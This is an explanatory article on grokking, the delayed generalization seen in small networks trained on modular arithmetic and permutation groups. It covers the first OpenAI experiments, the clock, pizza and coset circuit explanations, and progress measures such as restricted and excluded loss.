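# Grokking: the discovery of delayed generalization and the theories that tried to explain it

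## How grokking was discovered and what the first experiments showed

Grokking is a sudden rise in a neural network's accuracy on examples it has never seen, long after it has learned to answer its training examples correctly. Researchers at OpenAI noticed it by accident while training a very small network to do arithmetic with remainders. It has since become a standard test case for theories of generalization, the ability of a trained network to give right answers on new inputs. The networks take little computing power to train and are small enough to analyze in detail, and the delay can be so long that a theory's errors in predicting it are easy to see. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, were also interested because a network might change abruptly while the usual measurements stay flat, and they would like to find measurements that change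 earlier.

### The forgotten run

The OpenAI team was training a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to add numbers modulo 97. At first, as usual, the network got the sums in its training data right and the others wrong. "And then one day, we got lucky," the team's leader, Alethea Power, told a conference in San Francisco in September 2022. "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team member running the training had gone on vacation without stopping it. Automatic tests then alerted the rest of the team that the network had become accurate on sums it had never seen.

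The team took the name from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In the novel, to grok something is to understand it so deeply that one merges with it, according to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM.

Without the vacation, somebody would probably have ended the run early. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide for practitioners, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, gives the usual advice to watch the error on held-out data and stop training when it is about to get worse. Karpathy also describes accidentally leaving a model training over a winter break and finding in January that it was the best of its kind. So practitioners had some idea that longer training could help, but they had not seen a network go from guessing to near-perfect answers after all visible progress had stopped.

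The team first presented the work on 7 May 2021 at *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Harrison Edwards is the first author in the workshop's list, MATH-AI's *Accepted Papers*. Later work cites the version from January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues' *Grokking* (2022). OpenAI also published the code, and outsiders could repeat the experiments immediately because a run fits on a single graphics processor.

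### Training a network on a table of sums

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with twelve hours, 11 + 2 = 1. Modulo 5 the only numbers are 0 to 4, and any sum that reaches 5 starts again from 0, so 2 + 3 = 0 and 4 + 4 = 3. All the sums modulo 5 fit in a table of 25 cells, here with eight of the answers missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
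| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network learns from the seventeen visible sums, which are called the training set. The eight question marks are the test set. The network never trains on these, so researchers use them to check whether it has learned anything beyond the examples it saw.

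A network can get the seventeen right by storing them one by one, which doesn't help it with the other eight, or by computing the sum. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that computes outputs from inputs in a particular way. A memorizing circuit gives right answers only on the training examples, while a generalizing circuit computes the underlying rule and so fills in the question marks too. A network is overfitting when it does well on its training set and badly on its test set.

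The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. For the table above, it produces five logits for each sum, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An answer with logit z gets probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the answers. The loss measures how bad the network's predictions are. In these experiments, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Training changes the network to reduce the loss.

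Loss can change while accuracy stays the same, and much of the later argument about grokking depends on this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the network gives the right one a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 0. The right answer then has a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.13. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.02, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer was already correct. Training therefore continues to change a network after its training accuracy has reached 100%. On the test set, loss can also rise without a change in accuracy if the logits of wrong answers grow.

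Training changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The weight norm measures their overall size. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of 5. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. Practitioners use it to reduce overfitting because they think a network with small weights computes a simpler function.

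An optimizer is the rule that decides how far each weight moves at each training step. The optimizer in most grokking experiments is AdamW, which comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Its predecessor Adam moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and rescales the move according to how large that weight's recent slopes have been. Common software added weight decay to Adam by putting a penalty on large weights into the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter pointed out that under Adam this is not the same as shrinking the weights, because Adam rescales the penalty as well, and weights with large slopes shrink less than the others. AdamW keeps the two apart:

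new weight = old weight − η × (Adam's rescaled step) − η × λ × old weight

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1. With these values, weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step, which on its own would halve a weight in about 700 steps. This is strong compared with the decay used for large language models, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical λ of 0.1.

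### The design of the experiments

Power and colleagues used a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the input symbols. They trained it on twelve operations that each take two inputs and return one output. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division, a rule that divides or subtracts depending on whether the second number is odd, and five polynomials such as x² + y². Dividing x by y here means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 5, for example, 3/2 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

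The remaining three operations combined permutations of five objects, which are the 120 ways of rearranging them. Mathematicians call this collection S5. Doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single rearrangement in S5, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

The network received each equation as five symbols: first input, operation, second input, equals sign, answer. Only the answer counted toward the loss. Power and colleagues gave every number and every permutation its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7 or that 96 is next to 0. The network had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone, a task the researchers compared to solving a Sudoku. For each run, they trained the network on a random subset of the table and tested it on the rest.

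### A delay of hundreds of thousands of steps

The run that made the paper famous trained a network on division modulo 97, using half the table (4,656 equations) as the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues write that test accuracy begins to rise above chance after 1,000 times more steps than the network needed to fit its training data. Going by their curve, a factor of 1,000 better fits the end of the rise, and the rise begins at a factor somewhere above 100.

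Meanwhile, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which means that the network was putting less and less probability on the right answers. Only then did the loss fall. Researchers already knew that test loss can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent, chiefly from comparing networks of different sizes. Power and colleagues suspected that they had found a different phenomenon, because in some runs the second fall came tens of thousands of passes through the training data after the network had fit it, and the test accuracy never dipped along the way.

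For this run they used Adam without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. This run is the best-known example of grokking, so it counts against any explanation that requires weight decay.

For all the operations, a long delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest size that still let the network generalize within the allotted steps. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose closer together in time.

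### Less data, more time

Power and colleagues measured the effect of training set size most carefully on the product of two permutations in S5. They counted the steps until test accuracy first reached 99% and took the median over seven runs. With training sets of around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the full table, or 144 equations, going from 30% down to 25% would make that time five to eight times as long. But the time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to get shorter with less data.

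Within a range of dataset sizes, the final test accuracy stayed at 100%, and networks trained on fewer examples only took longer to reach it. This is odd because training on fewer examples ordinarily lowers a network's final test accuracy.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the training fraction raised to the power 2.04, so doubling the data cuts the wait about fourfold. More data also shortened the wait in the first experiments, but the formula does not match the size of the change in the S5 runs. It predicts that going from 30% to 25% of the data would lengthen the wait by a factor of about 1.5, far less than the factor of five in those runs. A power law of this kind seems to fail close to the smallest workable training set, where the delays are longest.

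### Which operations the network could learn

The network needed much more of the table for some operations than for others. It tended to need less for operations in which the order of the inputs makes no difference, such as x + y and x² + y², than for similar operations in which order matters. Power and colleagues thought this might be partly because transformers can treat the inputs alike by ignoring their positions. The network also generalized on the mixed rule that switches between division and subtraction, so a neat algebraic structure was not a requirement. On x³ + xy² + y, it memorized its training set but did not generalize within the experiment's 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table to train on.

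Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2, because the powers run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. Multiplying two of these numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4, so the multiplication table of the non-zero numbers modulo 5 is the addition table modulo 4 with the entries renamed. In the same way, multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 renamed, and division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 renamed. A network that sees only arbitrary symbols cannot tell such tables apart. The similar results are decent evidence that the network learns the pattern of the table, and that how hard an operation is for the network has little to do with how hard it is for people.

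### What helped, and the first guesses at a cause

Power and colleagues then varied the training method on S5. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other interventions. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Random noise in the training steps helped too. The network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

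All these comparisons stopped at 100,000 steps, so a method that appeared to fail may only have been slow. The famous division run would also have counted as a failure at that point. The weight decay result therefore shows how much data is enough within a given training time, but not whether networks without weight decay would have generalized later.

The networks are unlikely to have generalized because they lacked room to store all the answers. In an experiment described in an appendix, Power and colleagues replaced the answers of up to 3,000 training equations with answers taken from other equations. The networks still eventually reached 100% training accuracy, errors included, so they had ample capacity to memorize. Up to about 1,000 errors did little damage to generalization. Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment at the University of Maryland in which a network also had ample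 capacity and memorized the wrong answers, but after grokking it gave the correct answers even to the corrupted training examples.

Power and colleagues guessed that noise in training helped the networks generalize. Most runs computed each step from a random sample of the training set, which made the steps slightly erratic, and erratic steps might move a network out of sharp minima and into flat ones. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which the loss is lower than at nearby settings. It is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if it does not. Power and colleagues trained many networks on S5 until about half of them had generalized, and found that networks in sharper minima tended to have lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.80. The correlation is strong, but it comes from one dataset, and flatness could as easily be a result of generalizing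 as a cause of it. Noise is not essential, because some networks trained on a large enough share of the table generalized even when every step used the whole training set without added noise.

The team also projected the network's learned representations of the numbers modulo 97 onto a plane. The numbers lay on a circle, although the network had never received any information about their order.

### The questions this left

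In the same year, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues at MIT posed three questions in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, including why the network generalizes at all. A network that has memorized its training set already has a training loss near zero, and that loss doesn't measure accuracy on the rest of the table. The group also asked why the time to generalize grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size.

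It is still unclear when and why generalization comes late. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained more than a thousand small networks on a simple task with strings of ones and zeros, and showed that the delay depends heavily on the settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized the training data. Somewhat more produced grokking, still more made training and test loss fall together, and too much prevented the networks from learning anything. These results show which settings produce the delay, but they don't explain it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) still listed two open problems: why the delay occurs, and why networks often fail to grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

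The first experiments left open whether grokking occurs outside toy tasks. Power and colleagues wanted to know whether longer training could also make up for less data on other datasets. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" beside everything that networks now do. But grokking is not limited to transformers and tables of symbols. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that linear regression, one of the simplest models, goes through the same stages when trained by gradient descent with weight decay. It fits the training data early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and then reaches an arbitrarily small test error. Changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

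## The algorithm a network learns for modular addition

Power and colleagues saw that their network had arranged the numbers modulo 97 in a circle, but they did not know how it used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for a similar network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They used mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a trained network's weights and internal signals to find out what algorithm it runs. Their network adds two numbers by adding two angles, much as a clock hand adds hours by turning.

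The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Its input is three symbols: the two numbers, then an equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with a weight decay of 1. It soon fit these sums but generalized to the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

An input goes through four parts of the network. The embedding is a table that replaces each number with a list of 128 values. Attention then brings information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. Each of its four heads takes a weighted average of the information about the two numbers, with weights that depend on those numbers. The third part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Finally, the output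 layer computes the 113 logits as weighted sums of the neurons' outputs.

### From numbers to angles to an answer

**Step 1.** The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where 2π is a full turn and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle once, in order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before, so they go around 14 times. The network uses several such circles, and their frequencies are called its key frequencies.

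**Step 2.** Attention and the MLP find the point on the circle that belongs to the sum. Its coordinates follow from those of the two numbers:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, which brings it back to the same point.

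**Step 3.** The output layer compares this point with the point of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so the network needs only a weighted sum to compute the result. The result reaches 1, the highest value of a cosine, only if c is the right answer.

**Step 4.** The output layer adds up these cosines over all the key frequencies, each with its own positive weight. The total is the logit of c.

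Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into sine and cosine waves.

### An example: 3 + 6 modulo 7

Modulo 7, the sum of 3 and 6 is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2.

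The network has only the coordinates, which are (−0.901, 0.434) for 3 and (0.623, −0.782) for 6. The first identity gives −0.901 × 0.623 − 0.434 × (−0.782) = −0.22. The second gives 0.434 × 0.623 + (−0.901) × (−0.782) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2. Comparing them with the coordinates of each possible answer gives the following scores, here for frequencies 1 and 2:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
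| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62, a gap of 0.38. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so the wrong answers that scored highest on the first circle score low on the second. Adding the two scores widens the gap to 1.60.

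Modulo 113, a second frequency matters much more, because neighbouring points on the circle are much closer together. With any single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the right answer. To raise the difference between their logits to 10, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500. That takes large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

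At each frequency, different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores almost the same as the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113 of a turn. But at frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99. With equal weights on the five frequencies the network uses, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, a gap of 2.41. Multiplying the scores by about four is then enough for the same lead.

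### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves. They used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each of the 56 possible frequencies in the embedding. Only six were notably strong, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention weights, the neurons' outputs and the logits also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. These patterns are unlikely to be an accident, but they don't show what the network does with the waves.

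The output layer allows a more specific test. The 113 logits could depend on as many as 113 independent combinations of the neurons, but in this network ten were almost enough, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder had a norm of less than 0.55% of the whole. If the network runs the proposed algorithm, the ten combinations should equal cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), up to a constant factor. Over all inputs, these formulas explained 93–98% of the variance of the combinations. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance of the logits.

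The individual neurons are also consistent with this algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single key frequency and products of such waves explained more than 85% of the variance of the neuron's output. The weights from these neurons to the logits followed a wave of the same frequency. So the MLP consists largely of separate groups of neurons, one for each key frequency. The group for frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons.

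The last test was ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten combinations from the neurons' outputs, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. This was worse than guessing, since a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits cut the loss by 70%.

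Ablation is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence because it changes the network instead of relying on correlations alone. The collapse without the key frequencies is stronger evidence than the 70% improvement, because the loss was already so small that the improvement made no practical difference. Two measures based on the same ablations, restricted loss and excluded loss, can also be used to track the circuit during training.

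### How the neurons multiply

Step 2 requires products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which weighted sums alone cannot produce. Attention can, because it multiplies information about the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs. In this network, each head's attention weights closely followed a wave of one frequency. But only two of the four heads computed products for step 2, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two seemed only to amplify the embedding. The products for the other three key frequencies must therefore come from the MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis did not explain how the MLP works.

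Later work has largely filled this gap for simpler networks without attention. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. It applies ReLU and contributes to answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ + ψ). A single neuron is a poor guide to the sum, but when many neurons with random phases are averaged, everything cancels except 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the score from step 3. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a network with these weights giving the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

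Training can produce a similar arrangement. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency. Its input waves for the two numbers had the same phase, and its output wave had twice that phase. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the neurons' errors cancelled out. Most of this analysis used a network trained on the entire addition table, so it explains how the finished circuit works but not why generalization comes late.

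### How many networks use it

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main tests on four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm but with different key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. As in the first network, removing the key frequencies made each one perform worse than guessing.

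They also fitted the algorithm's formulas to 27 other networks that had generalized. These networks were trained on different amounts of data, or had a second layer, a modulus of 53 or 109, or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) in place of weight decay. They concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm. The cosines explained over 85% of the variance of the logits in most of these networks, but only 64% in one trained on 80% of the table and 71–74% in three with dropout. The detailed evidence comes from five networks, and the evidence for the others is weaker.

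### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and found that some networks use a different one, which they named the pizza. Both place the numbers on circles. The clock adds the two angles. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle and requires no multiplication. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite. Doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases. ReLU neurons can do the doubling by way of absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then

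|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 3 and 9 are opposite and add up to 12, while 4 and 10 are opposite and add up to 2. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the two sums apart.

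A second frequency helps here too. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 0.76 higher than the runner-up, compared with 1.60 higher for the clock.

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave both inputs the same fixed attention weight. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the difference between the inputs mattered much less.

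They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. As attention strength increased, the learned algorithm changed from the pizza to the clock, and this change happened at a higher attention strength in wider networks. All of these networks reached 100% accuracy on the held-out sums, so accuracy cannot show which algorithm a network has learned.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and only 6–12% of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Such a curve can still combine waves of several frequencies, so failing the test does not prove that a network adds without waves. Still, these figures make it hard to claim that every network that generalizes uses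 the algorithm from the first analysis.

### Other operations

The algorithm also works for some other operations with small changes. For subtraction, it reverses one of the angles. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition with the numbers relabeled, and the embedding can do the relabeling because it is a lookup table. The embedding can also give x the angle for x², so that the rest of the algorithm computes x² + y². This doesn't work for x³ + xy² + y, because the term xy² depends on both inputs. That may be one reason Power and colleagues' network did not generalize on it.

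This reasoning shows what a network could do, not necessarily what trained networks do. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a network that had learned modular addition as part of a larger arithmetic task. The signal entering one of the network's neurons matched the theoretical wave for frequency 11 almost perfectly.

The numbers modulo 113 under addition and the permutations of five objects (S5) both form groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn a single algorithm for all finite groups, which uses matrices in place of angles. These matrices come from a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. In modular addition, each frequency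 w provides a representation in which the matrix of a is a rotation by the angle wa.

In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices of a and b and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix of c and adds up the diagonal entries to get the trace. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For rotations, it equals 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the score from step 3.

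In a network trained on S5, two representations explained 85% of the variance of the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' outputs that matched the product matrix of one representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in 56 networks, covering seven groups and two architectures. But networks trained on the same group often used different representations when they started from different random weights. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of circuits, but which of those circuits a network learns depends partly on chance.

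Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects, but concluded instead that the networks work with cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all rearrangements that put object 5 in first place. In the vast majority of neurons, the signal from an input was nearly the same for all rearrangements in a coset. The signals from the two inputs cancel out exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, and enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer.

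They tested this on 128 networks trained on S5. If only cancellation matters, reversing the sign of both signals should do no harm, but reversing only one should sharply reduce accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to 0% when they reversed one. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron then responds whenever the signals fail to cancel. This did lower the loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

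Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a rearrangement is even or odd. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the traces. Much of the earlier evidence therefore fits both accounts, but the interventions support the coset account, at least for these two groups. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later described another mechanism, the ρ-set circuit, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

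### Is there one algorithm behind the variants?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) returned to modular addition with an explanation based on cosets. They patterned it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number modulo 15 from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the number is 14. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and only 14 is in both cosets.

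This method does not work directly for a prime such as 113, which cannot be split into smaller factors. But every frequency places certain numbers close together on its circle, as frequency 14 does with 0, 8 and 16. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. On their account, each neuron responds when the sum lies in a certain approximate coset, and the network finds the answer by combining several frequencies.

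They tested this on transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, using many moduli. In the first layer, the signal entering a neuron was nearly always the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in most networks. For modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, consistent with a theorem in the same paper. If each frequency contributes at most 1 to an answer's score, the theorem implies that four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.4. With twelve frequencies and a modulus of a million, the chance of a lead of more than 1.2 is at least 50%. The one clear exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding,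 which use every possible frequency. The network of He and colleagues, for example, used all 11 modulo 23. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Their claim concerns a general template that the clock and the pizza could carry out in different ways. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. Their argument depends on the phases of the two waves entering each neuron. If the phases are independent, averaging over the neurons leaves the clock's score, as in the calculation above. If they are equal, the average is that score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the pizza formula. Across hundreds of networks, the phases were nearly equal in transformers with ordinary attention and in those with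 fixed attention. They were also nearly equal in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding or mixing them first, had independent phases.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than their names suggest. But if both use the pizza algorithm, it is unclear why the difference between the inputs affected the logits so much more in one than in the other. All the networks in this comparison worked modulo 59, and the ones Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained themselves were trained on 90% of the table. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks generalized without delay when trained on 60% or more, so many of the newer networks probably did not grok. The result may not apply to the original network modulo 113, in which two attention heads computed products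 before the signal reached the neurons.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs and found products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to the first layer of neurons and found plain sums. Both can be right, since ReLU turns a sum of two waves into a signal that contains their products. Researchers still disagree about how much of the multiplication happens in attention, before the ReLU.

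## The view that generalization builds gradually before it shows

In a network that has grokked modular addition, hundreds of neurons work together to add numbers as angles. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the network may have been building this circuit throughout the long period when its test accuracy stayed flat. On this view, the jump in accuracy is the visible end of a smooth process. When grokking first became known, though, it was also reasonable to guess that the network made no progress toward generalizing until it found a good solution by chance.

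### A random walk or hidden progress

In *Grokking Grokking*, a blog post he labelled mostly speculative, Millidge (2022) suggested that a network reaches a generalizing solution by chance. He argued that in a network with far more weights than it needs, the many settings of the weights that fit the training data perfectly form one connected surface. Ordinary training brings the network to a more or less random point on this surface, where it probably generalizes badly. The training loss there is already zero, so reducing it no longer moves the weights, but the noise from training on random samples of the data still does. The network drifts across the surface until, perhaps much later, it reaches a region where it also gets unseen examples right. Weight decay would speed up the search if the good regions lie near zero, because it leaves less of the surface to explore.

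An unbiased random walk should leave a good region as easily as it enters one, yet networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalize. Millidge raised this problem in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) and suggested two explanations. First, noise tends to carry a network towards flatter parts of the loss surface. Where the loss rises steeply on either side, a random nudge raises it a lot and the correction that follows lands the network some distance away, whereas in flat surroundings the network returns to almost the same place. Second, flat regions take up much more room, so even an unbiased walk would spend most of its time in them. Both explanations assume that flatter solutions generalize better.

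Later versions of the idea differ in how large a role they give to randomness. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, kept the noise and modelled training as Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid. Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, argued that a network moves across the surface in a definite direction, towards a smaller weight norm, and proved this in the limit of extremely small learning rates and weight decay.

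Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 using the whole training set at every step, so there was no sampling noise to drive a random walk. The networks still grokked consistently, which is hard to explain with the original guess.

Nanda and colleagues drew instead on 2022 work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, which introduced the term progress measure for a quantity that changes smoothly during training and moves before performance visibly jumps. Barak's group studied sparse parity, a task in which the input is a string of ones and zeros and the answer depends on only a few of the positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a one, and 0 otherwise. With 50 positions of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible trios. Finding two of the right positions does not improve accuracy, because the third can still flip the answer. Accuracy therefore stays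 at the level of guessing and then rises abruptly.

A mathematical proof establishes that a network can make steady progress while its accuracy doesn't change at all. Averaged over all inputs, the slope of the loss is slightly different for the positions that matter than for the rest, and training amplifies this difference a little at every step. Judged by accuracy alone, training looks like blind search, and the number of steps before the jump grows with the size of the problem much as it would in such a search. Because the proof concerns the average over all inputs, it does not cover a network that has memorized a limited training set.

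### Two ways to measure a half-built circuit

Nanda and colleagues looked for similar progress in modular addition by turning two of their ablations into measures they could compute at any point in training. Both measures use the five key frequencies of the finished network.

For each possible answer, the network's logits form a table with one cell for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 waves. Only 20 of these waves, four for each key frequency, belong to the circuit that adds angles.

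**Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except the waves at the key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the network would do if the generalizing circuit alone produced the answers. Restricted loss can therefore fall while the network still gets the test sums wrong, if other parts of the network outweigh the circuit.

**Excluded loss** is the loss after deleting only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training data alone, to find out how well the network could still do from memory. A memorized answer affects a single cell of the table, and a spike in one cell is made up of all 12,769 waves in about equal amounts, so deleting 20 of them hardly changes it. But the deletion completely removes the generalizing circuit, which consists of those 20 waves. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network has begun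 to use that circuit even for sums it had already memorized.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the training of their main network into three phases. They counted time in epochs, or passes through the training data, each of which was a single training step.

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
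| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | stays high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
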